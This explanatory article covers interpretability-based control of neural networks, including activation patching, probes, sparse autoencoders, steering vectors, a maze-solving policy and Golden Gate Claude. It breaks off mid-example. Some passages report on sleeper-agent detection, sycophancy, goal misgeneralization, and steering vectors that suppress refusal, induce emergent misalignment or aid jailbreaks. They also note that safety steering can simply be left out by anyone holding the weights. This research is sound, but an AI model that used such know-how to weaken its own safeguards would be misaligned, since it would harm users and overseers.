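# Controlling a neural network by editing, freezing or unfreezing its internal parts

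## What can be changed inside a neural network, and when

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights step by step until the network does its task well. Language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, repeatedly predict the next piece of a text. Developers mostly control these models from the outside, by writing instructions into the prompt or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

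Another approach is to find the part of the network that carries a behaviour, then change, freeze or unfreeze it. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to image generators of the mid-2010s, in which moving an internal vector along a fixed direction changed the expression on a generated face. In 2017 researchers found a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, a single unit whose value they could fix to push the generated text towards a chosen sentiment. Such work now belongs largely to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of that field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that finding an internal mechanism, and even confirming by experiment that it causes a behaviour, does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour.

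### Weights, activations and the path of one token

While a network runs, its weights stay the same and its activations change. Activations are the temporary numbers it computes for a particular input. Chris Olah, in an informal note on interpretability, compares weights to a compiled program and activations to the contents of the program's memory. An altered weight stays altered for every later input, but a researcher who alters an activation must do so again at every step where the effect should hold.

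Nearly all current language models are transformers. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a transformer splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the stream as a communication channel between layers. The stream may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

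The last token, "in", starts with a vector that contains nothing about Rome or amphitheatres. In each layer, an attention block first brings in information from the other tokens. The block has several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the stream of "in" by one matrix to get a query, and the stream of each token up to and including "in" by another to get keys. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that token. The head then takes a weighted sum of further vectors computed from those tokens and adds the result to the stream of "in". This lets information about the Colosseum reach the position where the model makes its prediction.

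Next comes the feed-forward block, or MLP, which treats each token separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function (one common choice turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. It adds the outcome to the stream. Barez and colleagues associate attention mainly with moving information and MLPs with transforming it and retrieving facts. If *h* is the stream on entering a layer, and normalisation steps are left aside, the layer computes:

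*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

GPT-3 has 96 such layers. After the last one, another matrix turns the stream of "in" into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In a competent model, "Rome" gets a high score.

Because each block adds its output to the stream, the final vector equals the starting vector plus the contributions of all the blocks. A researcher can therefore subtract one contribution, or add a vector that no block produced, and let the rest of the computation continue. The individual numbers in the stream need not mean anything because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space together with the matrices that act on it would not change the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors along which a concept or behaviour seems to vary. The projection of an activation onto a direction measures how far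 the activation extends along it. Many concepts fit this picture approximately, though Barez and colleagues list counterexamples and treat it as a useful approximation. Models may also represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The directions must then overlap, so changing an activation along one can affect others.

### Editing, freezing and freeing

Editing changes a value, freezing holds it fixed, and unfreezing lets it vary again. All three apply to activations while the model runs and to weights during training. For example, if an activation is (3, 1) and a weight matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), the first output is 1×3 + 0×1 = 3 and the second is 2×3 + 1×1 = 7.

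A researcher might edit the activation by overwriting the 3 with 0, which changes the output to (0, 1) for this run only. Ablation means setting a component's contribution to zero or to its average value, and clamping means forcing a number to any chosen value. The researcher could instead add a steering vector such as (0, 2), which turns the activation into (3, 3) and the output into (3, 9). Editing the weights by changing the 2 in the matrix to 0 makes the current output (3, 1) and also affects every later input whose first number is not zero.

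Freezing an activation matters when something earlier in the network changes. Suppose an upstream edit would raise the first number from 3 to 5. Without freezing, the second output rises to 2×5 + 1 = 11. If the researcher freezes the first number at 3, the output stays at 7, and any remaining effect of the edit must travel by another route. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes path patching, which uses this principle to let a change in one component reach only one other chosen component.

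Freezing a weight means skipping its updates during training. Suppose the second output should be 5 instead of 7. Ordinary training changes each weight in proportion to its share in the error. With a step size of 0.1, one step turns the row (2, 1) into (1.4, 0.8), and the output is exactly 5. If the 2 is frozen, training can change only the other weight, which settles at −1 after many steps and also gives 5. Adding −2 to the output gives the same result without changing either weight. All three fixes give 5 on the example used to make them, but they give different outputs for another activation, (1, 3).

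| Change | Second output for (3, 1) | Second output for (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 |
| Train both weights | 5 | 3.8 |
| Freeze the first weight, train the other | 5 | −1 |
| Add −2 to the output | 5 | 3 |

Freezing part of a network does not stop training from changing the behaviour that depends on it, because training can reach the same result by adjusting the unfrozen parts. The choice of what to freeze also affects how the network behaves on inputs outside its training data.

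The last row of the table is a small example of a general equivalence between steering and changing a bias. A layer of the form W*h* + *b* multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a constant vector *b*, the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, note that adding a steering vector to the output amounts to changing *b*. This shifts the output by the same amount for every input, whereas the effect of changing W depends on the input. The methods also differ greatly in how many numbers they adjust. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, retraining everything means adjusting about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning, freezes W and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to W. At rank 8, a typical small setting, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, while a steering vector has 4,096.

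### Finding the part

A linear probe is the simplest way to locate a direction. Researchers collect activations from inputs with and without some property, such as true and false statements, and train a small classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's weights define the direction. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, provided that the same kind of probe does much worse when trained on randomly shuffled labels.

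Researchers can find a direction without training a classifier by subtracting one average activation from another. If the average activation is (3, 1) when a model behaves one way and (1, 1) when it behaves the other way, the difference, (2, 0), is a candidate direction. They can use it to detect the behavior or add it to the activations as a steering vector. Barez and colleagues describe a detector built this way for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger such as the year 2024 appears. The detector came from the difference between activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, although none of the examples used to build it contained the trigger.

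Both methods require a researcher to name the concept first, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary, and people or other models label the features afterwards. Anthropic made Golden Gate Claude by turning up one such feature. The sums only approximate the original activations. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), a dictionary of 16,384 features for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B model produced reconstructions with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the originals, where 1 would mean the same direction.

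Activation patching tests a part of a network by replacing its activations. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, illustrates it with two prompts. The model first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. It then processes "The Colosseum is in" and gives its normal answer, "Rome". In a third run, the researcher repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two cases. Repeating the test across layers and tokens produces a map of where the model carries that information.

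The parts that patching identifies depend on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model represents the language, while patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" would locate what determines the kind of answer wanted. Copying from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether a part is sufficient to restore it, and copying the other way tests whether the part is necessary. The two tests can disagree, because restoring one component achieves nothing when the behaviour needs two together, and breaking one achieves nothing when either is enough. Real models contain such backups, so an important part can look minor when it is disabled. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, other components made up for about 70% of the effect lost when researchers disabled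 one.

### Why a readable part may not matter

A probe can find information that the model never uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a clear case in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations at the objects' positions changed the model's answer, although probes could barely read the total from them. In the final layers, probes could easily read the total from the same positions, but patching them had no effect. The paper tentatively suggests that attention had by then stopped carrying information from these positions to the summary token, which produces the answer.

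Tiwari and colleagues looked for the same gap in a language model. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively, then ranked the autoencoder's features by how closely each aligned with an existing truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 22 of the top 200 features appeared on both lists. Removing these shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe ranked highly had little effect, flipping about 6% of answers, though removing random features flipped only 1%. The stronger effect of the shared features is not very surprising, since they were chosen partly for the answer's sensitivity to them. The difference also narrowed when the researchers chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, with shared features flipping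 12.2% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%.

In one test from the same experiment, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False". The intervention had made the model say "False" more often without making it more honest.

### Four tests of control

The first test of any intervention is whether it changes the intended behaviour, and the Gemma result shows why "intended" matters. Barez and colleagues propose scores for parts of this question, such as necessity, the share of the model's performance on a behaviour that disappears when researchers ablate a given part of the network. A fair comparison also requires ablating random parts of the same size, since damage anywhere may change the model's behaviour.

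The second is whether the change generalizes to new phrasings, topics and situations. Steering vectors often weaken on tasks that differ only somewhat from the examples used to make them, and no error appears when one stops working.

The third concerns side effects. Barez and colleagues define specificity as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. An edit that moves the target by 30 points and two controls by 5 points each scores 0.75. The score only reflects side effects on the chosen controls, and the most common side effect is a general loss of competence. Xu and colleagues compared steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes on two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. With all three methods, the model's preference for the target concept rose with the strength of the intervention and then levelled off. Its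 ability to produce a coherent, relevant answer was greatest near zero strength and fell as the intervention grew stronger. They suggest that strong interventions move activations outside the region that later layers learned to handle in training.

The fourth test is whether the change survives further training or deliberate attempts to defeat it, such as adversarial prompts. Many changes do not. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that safety fine-tuning often suppresses abilities without removing them from the model, so later fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can bring the suppressed behaviour back. Lasting changes are possible but can take more work. Models with 6.9 billion parameters resisted 10,000 steps of training on biological-threat material after their developers had filtered such material out of the original training data.

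### The case for working from the inside

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of steering two Gemma models towards given concepts. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute part of this. They find that autoencoders come close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method, on the same benchmark when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. Prompting still has the advantage of needing no access to the model's internals, and it tends to work better as models become better at following instructions.

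The argument for internal methods therefore rests mostly on other qualities. Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering is a form of model adaptation and should be judged by the same criteria as the alternatives. They compare fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape, prompting to choosing a starting point, and steering to deflecting the path. Fine-tuning suits global, permanent changes, but it takes more resources and can erase other abilities. Prompting is quick and takes few resources, but results can vary with the wording and the order of examples, and instructions can become less effective in long conversations. Steering suits local or temporary changes. It leaves the weights untouched, so an operator can adjust its strength or switch it off at once, and the simpler methods need only a few contrasting examples and no training. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) reports that trained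 steering interventions often need about a tenth as many parameters as adapters that modify weights.

Precision is the most attractive of these promised benefits, but also the least certain. Ostermann and colleagues rate steering highly for specificity, but they describe their ratings, drawn from published results, as indicative, and list entangled concepts and unintended side effects among the open problems. Reversibility is a drawback when the purpose is safety, because a steering vector that separate code adds at run time is easy to leave out. Anyone who has a copy of the model's weights can run it without the vector, just as they can run it without the developer's filters.

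## Adding a steering vector to a maze-solving network and to language models

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, redirected a small neural network by editing its activations. The network controls a mouse in a maze and was rewarded in training each time the mouse reached a piece of cheese. It is easy to tell whether an edit has worked by checking whether the mouse changes its route. Researchers also add steering vectors to language models, where success is much harder to judge.

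### The channels that track the cheese

Another group, Langosco and colleagues, had trained the network for a study of how learned goals go wrong. It has 3.5 million weights in 15 convolutional layers, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and gives a probability for each of five actions (moving in one of four directions or staying put). It has no memory of earlier steps.

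During training, the cheese was always within the 5×5 squares at the top right of the maze. When later tests placed it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes fetched it and sometimes walked towards the top-right corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the network competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,200 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a "decision square". The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances in the maze predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which should not matter because the mouse has to walk around walls.

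About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16×16 numbers, called channels. Each position in a grid corresponds roughly to a region of the maze. By moving the cheese and watching the channels, the researchers found 11 whose positive values moved with it.

They then tested these channels with a form of activation patching, replacing their activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, using activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, this swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the cheese was in a different place. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's location, but also something else. Averaging over every square of 30 mazes gave weaker support, with action probabilities shifting by 0.88% when the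 cheese locations matched and by 1.26% when the other maze was random.

### Hiding the cheese and moving the target

To make a "cheese vector", the researchers ran the network twice on the same maze with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese and once without, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They subtracted this vector at every step of the mouse's walk. At the starting square, this trivially restores the activations of the maze without cheese. Elsewhere the activations differ, so the same vector was not guaranteed to work. In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023), in a post also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, report that adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements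 incoherent, so the effect did not come from disturbing the activations alone.

Adding the cheese vector did almost nothing. Turner and colleagues suggest that the vector controls whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. If so, a stronger signal would not help once the network has detected it. Subtracting the vector also worked in other mazes, but only when their cheese lay within about two squares of the original position. A second vector also worked in only one direction. Adding it drew the mouse towards the top-right corner, but subtracting it did not push the mouse away.

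The researchers could also steer the mouse toward a location they chose. They set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5, in channel 55 at the position matching the target. The mouse often went there, but sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the shortest path to the target. In 13×13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are probabilities per step, so they don't measure how often the mouse arrives. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would follow the path exactly only about 3% of the time, although it might still arrive by a detour. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network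 has other cheese-tracking parts they did not find.

The edits worked best for targets near the path from the mouse's starting point at the bottom left to the top-right corner. The probability of reaching a target fell with its distance from that path, though the edits raised it at every distance. The team did not measure how often the mouse reached particular corners. When a reader asked, one of them guessed about 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right.

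### Retargeting an internal search

In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a much more ambitious edit, which he called retargeting the search. If training gives a model a general search process, which takes a target as input and looks for ways to reach it, and the model also forms its own internal concept of what people want from it, researchers could locate both and make that concept the target of the search. They would not need to define the goal through training examples.

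The maze experiments support one part of this idea by showing that people can redirect a trained network by overwriting a target in its activations, without knowing how the later layers use it. They do not show that the network contains a search process. Mini and colleagues found no part that compares routes, and straight-line distance influences the network's behavior, which one would not expect of an efficient planner. They also found no single place that holds the goal, since several channels track the cheese and the corner also attracts the mouse. The edit was unusually easy to write because a place in the maze corresponds to a position in the activation grid, while a target such as "what the user wants" has no such obvious format.

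One reader of the post also objected that channel 55 may represent the network's belief about where the cheese is, rather than its goal. Changing a belief can redirect a simple agent, but the commenter expected this to become unreliable in a capable agent that makes complicated plans. An author replied that any motivation must consist of simpler computations, and that a signal about location can be one of them. The author agreed that retargeting was probably impractical for very advanced AI, and valued the work more for what it showed about how training forms goals. One result gives the commenter's view some support: subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture.

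### Contrastive activation addition

A language model has no map on which to mark a target, but researchers can steer it with the difference between two average activations. In contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2024, the averages come from questions with two opposed answers. One answer shows the behaviour, such as sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and the other does not. The researcher records the activation *h* at the answer in both cases and computes:

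*v* = mean(*h* with the behaviour) − mean(*h* without it)

While the model writes, the researcher adds the vector at a chosen strength α:

*h′* = *h* + α*v*

Suppose two examples with the behaviour give the activations (4, 1) and (2, 3), and the same two without it give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (3, 2) and (1, 2), so their difference, *v*, is (2, 0). If the activation in a new conversation is (0, 5), adding *v* with a strength of 1.5 gives (3, 5), and a strength of −1 gives (−2, 5). The second number does not change because its average is the same in both sets of examples.

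A steering vector's effect depends heavily on the layer where it is added. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, searched every layer of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for where the vector most affected multiple-choice answers. The best layers were between 35% and 52% of the way through the network in three models, and between 63% and 70% in Qwen2.5. A middle layer is a plausible place to add the vector because the model has already processed the question and still has layers left that can act on the change.

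The researcher must also decide which tokens to steer. Raj adds the vector from the start of the model's answer, while other methods also add it to the prompt, which changes how the model processes the question. The same α can be weak in one model and overwhelming in another because activations differ in size, so Raj also reports the length of α*v* divided by the typical length of the residual stream. In the example, with α at 1.5, the added vector has length 3 and the original activation has length 5, so the relative strength is 0.6.

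### Predicting which behaviours resist steering

Early demonstrations of CAA reported average effects, which were often good. In 2024, Tan and colleagues examined how reliable the method was. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that they found reliability depended heavily on the behaviour, some behaviours could not be steered at all, and vectors often failed when the prompts changed. They scored a behaviour's steerability by applying its vector at several strengths and measuring how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose with strength.

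Braun looked for the cause in the activations used to build the vectors. The study tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, Braun built a vector from 250 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 other questions.

Two properties of the training activations predicted how well steering worked. One is how closely the differences within the individual pairs agree in direction. In the earlier example, the differences were (3, 0) and (1, 0), which both point the same way as *v*. Differences of (3, 4) and (1, −4) would also average to (2, 0), but that vector describes neither of them well, since their cosine similarities to it are only 0.6 and 0.24. Braun found that when the differences agreed more closely, steering had a larger average effect and backfired on a smaller share of questions.

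The other property is how well the vector's direction separates the two kinds of activation. Braun divided the distance between their averages by their typical spread. If the averages are 2 apart, a spread of 0.5 gives a score of 4 and almost no overlap, while a spread of 2 gives a score of 1 and substantial overlap. Steering also tended to be more reliable when the score was higher.

A developer can compute both measures before steering, so they are useful as a warning. But they come from one fairly old model, and a correlation across 36 datasets cannot reliably predict what will happen on a particular prompt. They also do not suggest an easy fix. For most behaviours, 150 pairs already gave nearly the same vector as 500, so more examples of the same kind would change little. Braun concludes that some behaviours do not lie along a single straight direction.

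### Inputs that move the wrong way

A steering vector can work well on average and still have the opposite of the intended effect for some users. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, applied an anti-sycophancy vector to Qwen3-14B and measured how far it moved the model's preference between two answers on each of 128 questions. The average shift was 4.23 in the intended direction, but on at least seven questions (about 5%), the vector moved the preference the wrong way by 1.50 or more.

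This can happen because CAA adds the same vector to every input. Suppose the behaviour raises some activation by 5 in two training examples and lowers it by 1 in a third. The average difference is +3, so the vector pushes inputs like the third away from the behaviour.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the average effect was specific to this direction. None of 320 random directions had as large an effect, after the team adjusted all of them to disturb unrelated text equally. This test is fairly easy to pass, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given vector. For a harder test, they rebuilt the vector 320 times, each time swapping the two answers in a random selection of the pairs. Four of these vectors had a larger effect than the original, so the original failed the strict threshold the team had set in advance. But all four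 pointed largely the same way as the original, with cosine similarities above 0.8, so their larger effects are little evidence against the original direction.

### What stronger steering costs

Increasing α strengthens a vector's effect. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested different values of α with 150 concepts and 50 prompts on three small models, producing 1.4 million answers. Another model labelled each answer as too weakly steered, successful, or too strongly steered to address the prompt coherently. As α rose, the share of successes first grew and then shrank. Across all the values tested, 11% to 23% of answers succeeded, depending on the model and how the vector was built. Formatting habits such as using emojis were harder to produce than personas or topics.

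Geometry explains part of the damage. The activations (0, 5) and (0, −5) point in opposite directions. Adding *v* = (2, 0) at a strength of 20 changes them to (40, 5) and (40, −5), whose cosine similarity is 0.97. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each block, so the later layers receive almost the same input for both prompts. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) cites a proof by Taimeskhanov and colleagues that this rescaling drives the model's output scores towards a limit that does not depend on the prompt.

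A model can start to lose ability well before its text breaks down. Raj allowed accuracy to fall by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three tests of general knowledge, science and common sense. Each limit applied to 56 combinations of seven behaviours, four models and two steering directions. For each combination, Raj chose the most effective steering strength within the limit and then checked it on new questions.

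| Permitted loss | Combinations where some steering was allowed | Still effective and within the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The effect on behaviour was almost as large on new questions, where the probability of the target answer moved by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 12.5 on the questions used for selection. Most failures came from lost ability, although the figures for the strictest limit partly reflect statistical noise, since even 1,500 questions are too few to establish a loss of under one point with much confidence.

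The limits also protected only the abilities that Raj had included. With the 3-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10 points on average. That test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases.

Steering also worked less well when the models wrote free text instead of choosing between two answers. On a scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy averaged 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering, as intended. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. Refusal fell with negative steering but did not rise with positive steering, much as the cheese vector had worked in only one direction.

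### From chat to agents

Developers usually tune a vector's strength on single questions in a chat. An agent's context also includes tool descriptions, strict output formats and a growing record of earlier steps. In both settings, Pinto tested vectors that induce or suppress refusal, using about 200 prompts at a range of strengths and an agent framework with dummy tools. Pinto estimated the strength that produced half of the full effect in each setting. The units differ between models, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

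| Model and vector | Half the effect in chat | Half the effect in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B, suppress refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, suppress refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, induce refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 |

Three of the models needed less steering as agents than in chat. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector that suppresses refusal worked at about a third of its chat strength. Llama needed more steering as an agent than in chat, but this result is less certain because it loses statistical significance when Pinto restricts the range of strengths. Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear difference.

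These results are evidence against the common practice of measuring transfer at a single strength, by dividing a vector's effect in the agent by its effect in chat. For the vector that induces refusal in Qwen2.5-7B, this ratio was about 10 at one strength and 0.84 at another. The ratio is large at low strengths, where the vector has begun to work in the agent but hardly affects chat, and close to 1 at high strengths, where both effects are near their maximum. In all five cases where Pinto could make the comparison, the same vector appeared to have a larger effect in the agent than in chat at one strength and a smaller effect at another.

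Pinto also excluded two cases in which a half-effect strength lay beyond the range of reliable readings. In one, a vector inducing refusal in OLMo-2-7B had almost its full effect in the agent at a strength of 30 but none at 43, by which point the text had broken down. A curve fitted through these points would have wrongly suggested that the agent needed far more steering than the chat model.

### Broad misbehaviour from a narrow vector

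In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on insecure code could make it give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a steering vector could have the same effect without changing the model's weights.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 programming requests, and averaged the differences between their activations to get a steering vector. They then added this vector to the original model at a strength of 3 and gave it harmful requests from two safety benchmarks. Without steering, the original model gave no coherent harmful answers. The fine-tuned model gave such answers to 19.8% of requests on one benchmark and 28.7% on the other. The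 steered model gave them to 23.3% and 35.3%. Steering also produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in the five other models they tested. Vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code caused no comparable increase.

The likely explanation is that averaging over thousands of requests tends to cancel out the details of individual programs and leave whatever the fine-tuning changed in all of them. If that includes a general tendency to cause harm, adding the vector produces that tendency on every subject. Consistent with this, the steered model's harmful answers contained much less stray code than the fine-tuned model's.

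The effect depended heavily on the strength of the steering vector. On one benchmark, harmful answers rose from 0.3% at a strength of 1 to 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to zero at 5. Only 4 of the model's 313 answers were coherent at that strength, so the fall doesn't mean it had become safe again. At a strength of 3, the rate of harmful answers in this experiment was 12.8%, well below the 23.3% in the main comparison, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact rates.

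It is less clear that all of this is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues stress that a misaligned model may still refuse harmful requests and show its misalignment in answers to open questions. Both benchmarks measure compliance with harmful requests, so some of what Cao and colleagues measured may be weakened refusal. Weakened refusal would still be a serious side effect, and vectors built without harmful data can cause it. Cao and colleagues cite work by Xiong and colleagues in which vectors meant to enforce a structured output format, or to stop a model refusing innocent requests, made jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training) more successful.

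### Better source activations and adjustable strength

Some of these failures may come from building the vector out of the wrong activations. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) kept the steering step the same and varied the text and tokens used to build the vector. For instance, to make a model use many emojis, a researcher can record its activations either as it processes a finished answer full of emojis, or at the last token before it answers a prompt that tells it to use emojis.

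Ye and colleagues tested three models on mentioning a concept, adopting a style, refusing, and writing readable nonsense. An answer counted as a success only if it showed the behaviour and remained readable. Vectors from the last token of the prompt succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over finished answers. They conclude that a useful vector captures what the model is about to do rather than what the text already contains. Results on simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, supported this conclusion, as vectors taken just before the answer worked far better than those taken from text that included it.

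The activation before an answer also reflects the question's topic and the chat format. To remove these, Ye and colleagues subtracted the activation for the same final question without the instructions and examples that called for the behaviour. With averaged vectors, this had a success rate of 86% in Gemma-2-9B and 55% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 60% and 35% for the usual subtraction of contrasting examples. These scores are the best from a search over many layers and strengths, so success would probably be lower with settings fixed in advance. Activations from before the answer still had an advantage when the team chose settings on one set of questions and tested them on another.

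Braun's results seem to conflict with this. Braun compared seven prompt formats, including some in which activations were recorded before the answer, and found that they performed about equally well. The results may differ because Braun measured preferences between given answers, while Ye and colleagues judged written text. Raj found that success at shifting preferences does not always carry over to written text.

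Another approach is to make the steering depend on the input. Activation capping, for example, changes an activation only when it leaves a permitted range. Fan and colleagues kept the vector fixed and adjusted its strength. Their method generates the first few tokens with steering, runs the model over the same tokens without it, and compares the activations at several layers. A classifier then predicts whether the full answer will be too weakly steered, successfully steered or incoherent. On concepts absent from its training data, its score averaged over the three outcomes was about 0.7 out of a perfect 1.

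With these predictions, Fan and colleagues could choose a strength without generating and judging a full answer for every candidate. They report results close to those of an exhaustive search with a small fraction of the computation. However, the method only helps if some strength works, and for some concepts the model goes from too little steering to incoherence within a very narrow range of strengths.

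## Turning up one feature in Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, steered Claude 3 Sonnet using one of millions of directions, or features, that a sparse autoencoder had found in the model. This feature was active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge. The autoencoder found the feature without anyone first choosing a behaviour and collecting examples of it.

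For 24 hours, the public could talk to a version of the model in which Anthropic held the feature at a high value. *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's announcement of the demonstration, explained that this version would recommend spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If a user wanted a love story, it wrote about a car that could not wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic did this without adding instructions to the prompt or fine-tuning the model. It called the edit "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. Later measurements clearly show that such edits are powerful, but give less support for calling them precise.

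### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes an activation *x* and computes one number for each feature:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

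Here *e*ᵢ is a vector and *b*ᵢ a number, both learned in training, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The second layer, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction *d*ᵢ by its value and adds up the results, along with a constant vector *b*, to approximate the original activation:

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

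The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the value of every active feature, so training pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation from only a few features. The number λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

Suppose a dictionary has only two features, cooking with direction (1, 0) and the bridge with direction (0, 1). The constant vector is zero, λ is 2, and the encoder subtracts 1 from each number in the activation before applying ReLU. A question about pasta produces the activation (4, 1). The encoder gives cooking a value of 3 and the bridge a value of 0, so the reconstruction is (3, 0). The squared error is 1² + 1² = 2 and the penalty is 2 × 3 = 6, for a total of 8. A perfect reconstruction would need the values 4 and 1, which would bring the penalty and the total to 10. Using fewer and smaller values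 therefore gives a lower total here, despite the error in the reconstruction.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The larger dictionaries captured finer distinctions but had more unused features. In the largest, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

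The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from this largest dictionary. Almost all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on references to other bridges and tourist attractions. It also activated on descriptions of the bridge in several languages, such as Japanese and Russian, and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

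### Clamping the feature

To hold a feature at a chosen value, Templeton and colleagues edited the residual stream at every token, including the tokens of the user's question. In the example with two features, suppose the bridge feature never exceeds 1 in ordinary text and the researcher wants to clamp it to ten times that maximum. The edit has four steps:

1. The encoder turns the activation (4, 1) into a value of 3 for cooking and 0 for the bridge.
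2. The researcher replaces the 0 with 10.
3. The decoder turns the values 3 and 10 into the vector (3, 10).
4. The researcher adds back (1, 1), the part of the original activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which gives (4, 11).

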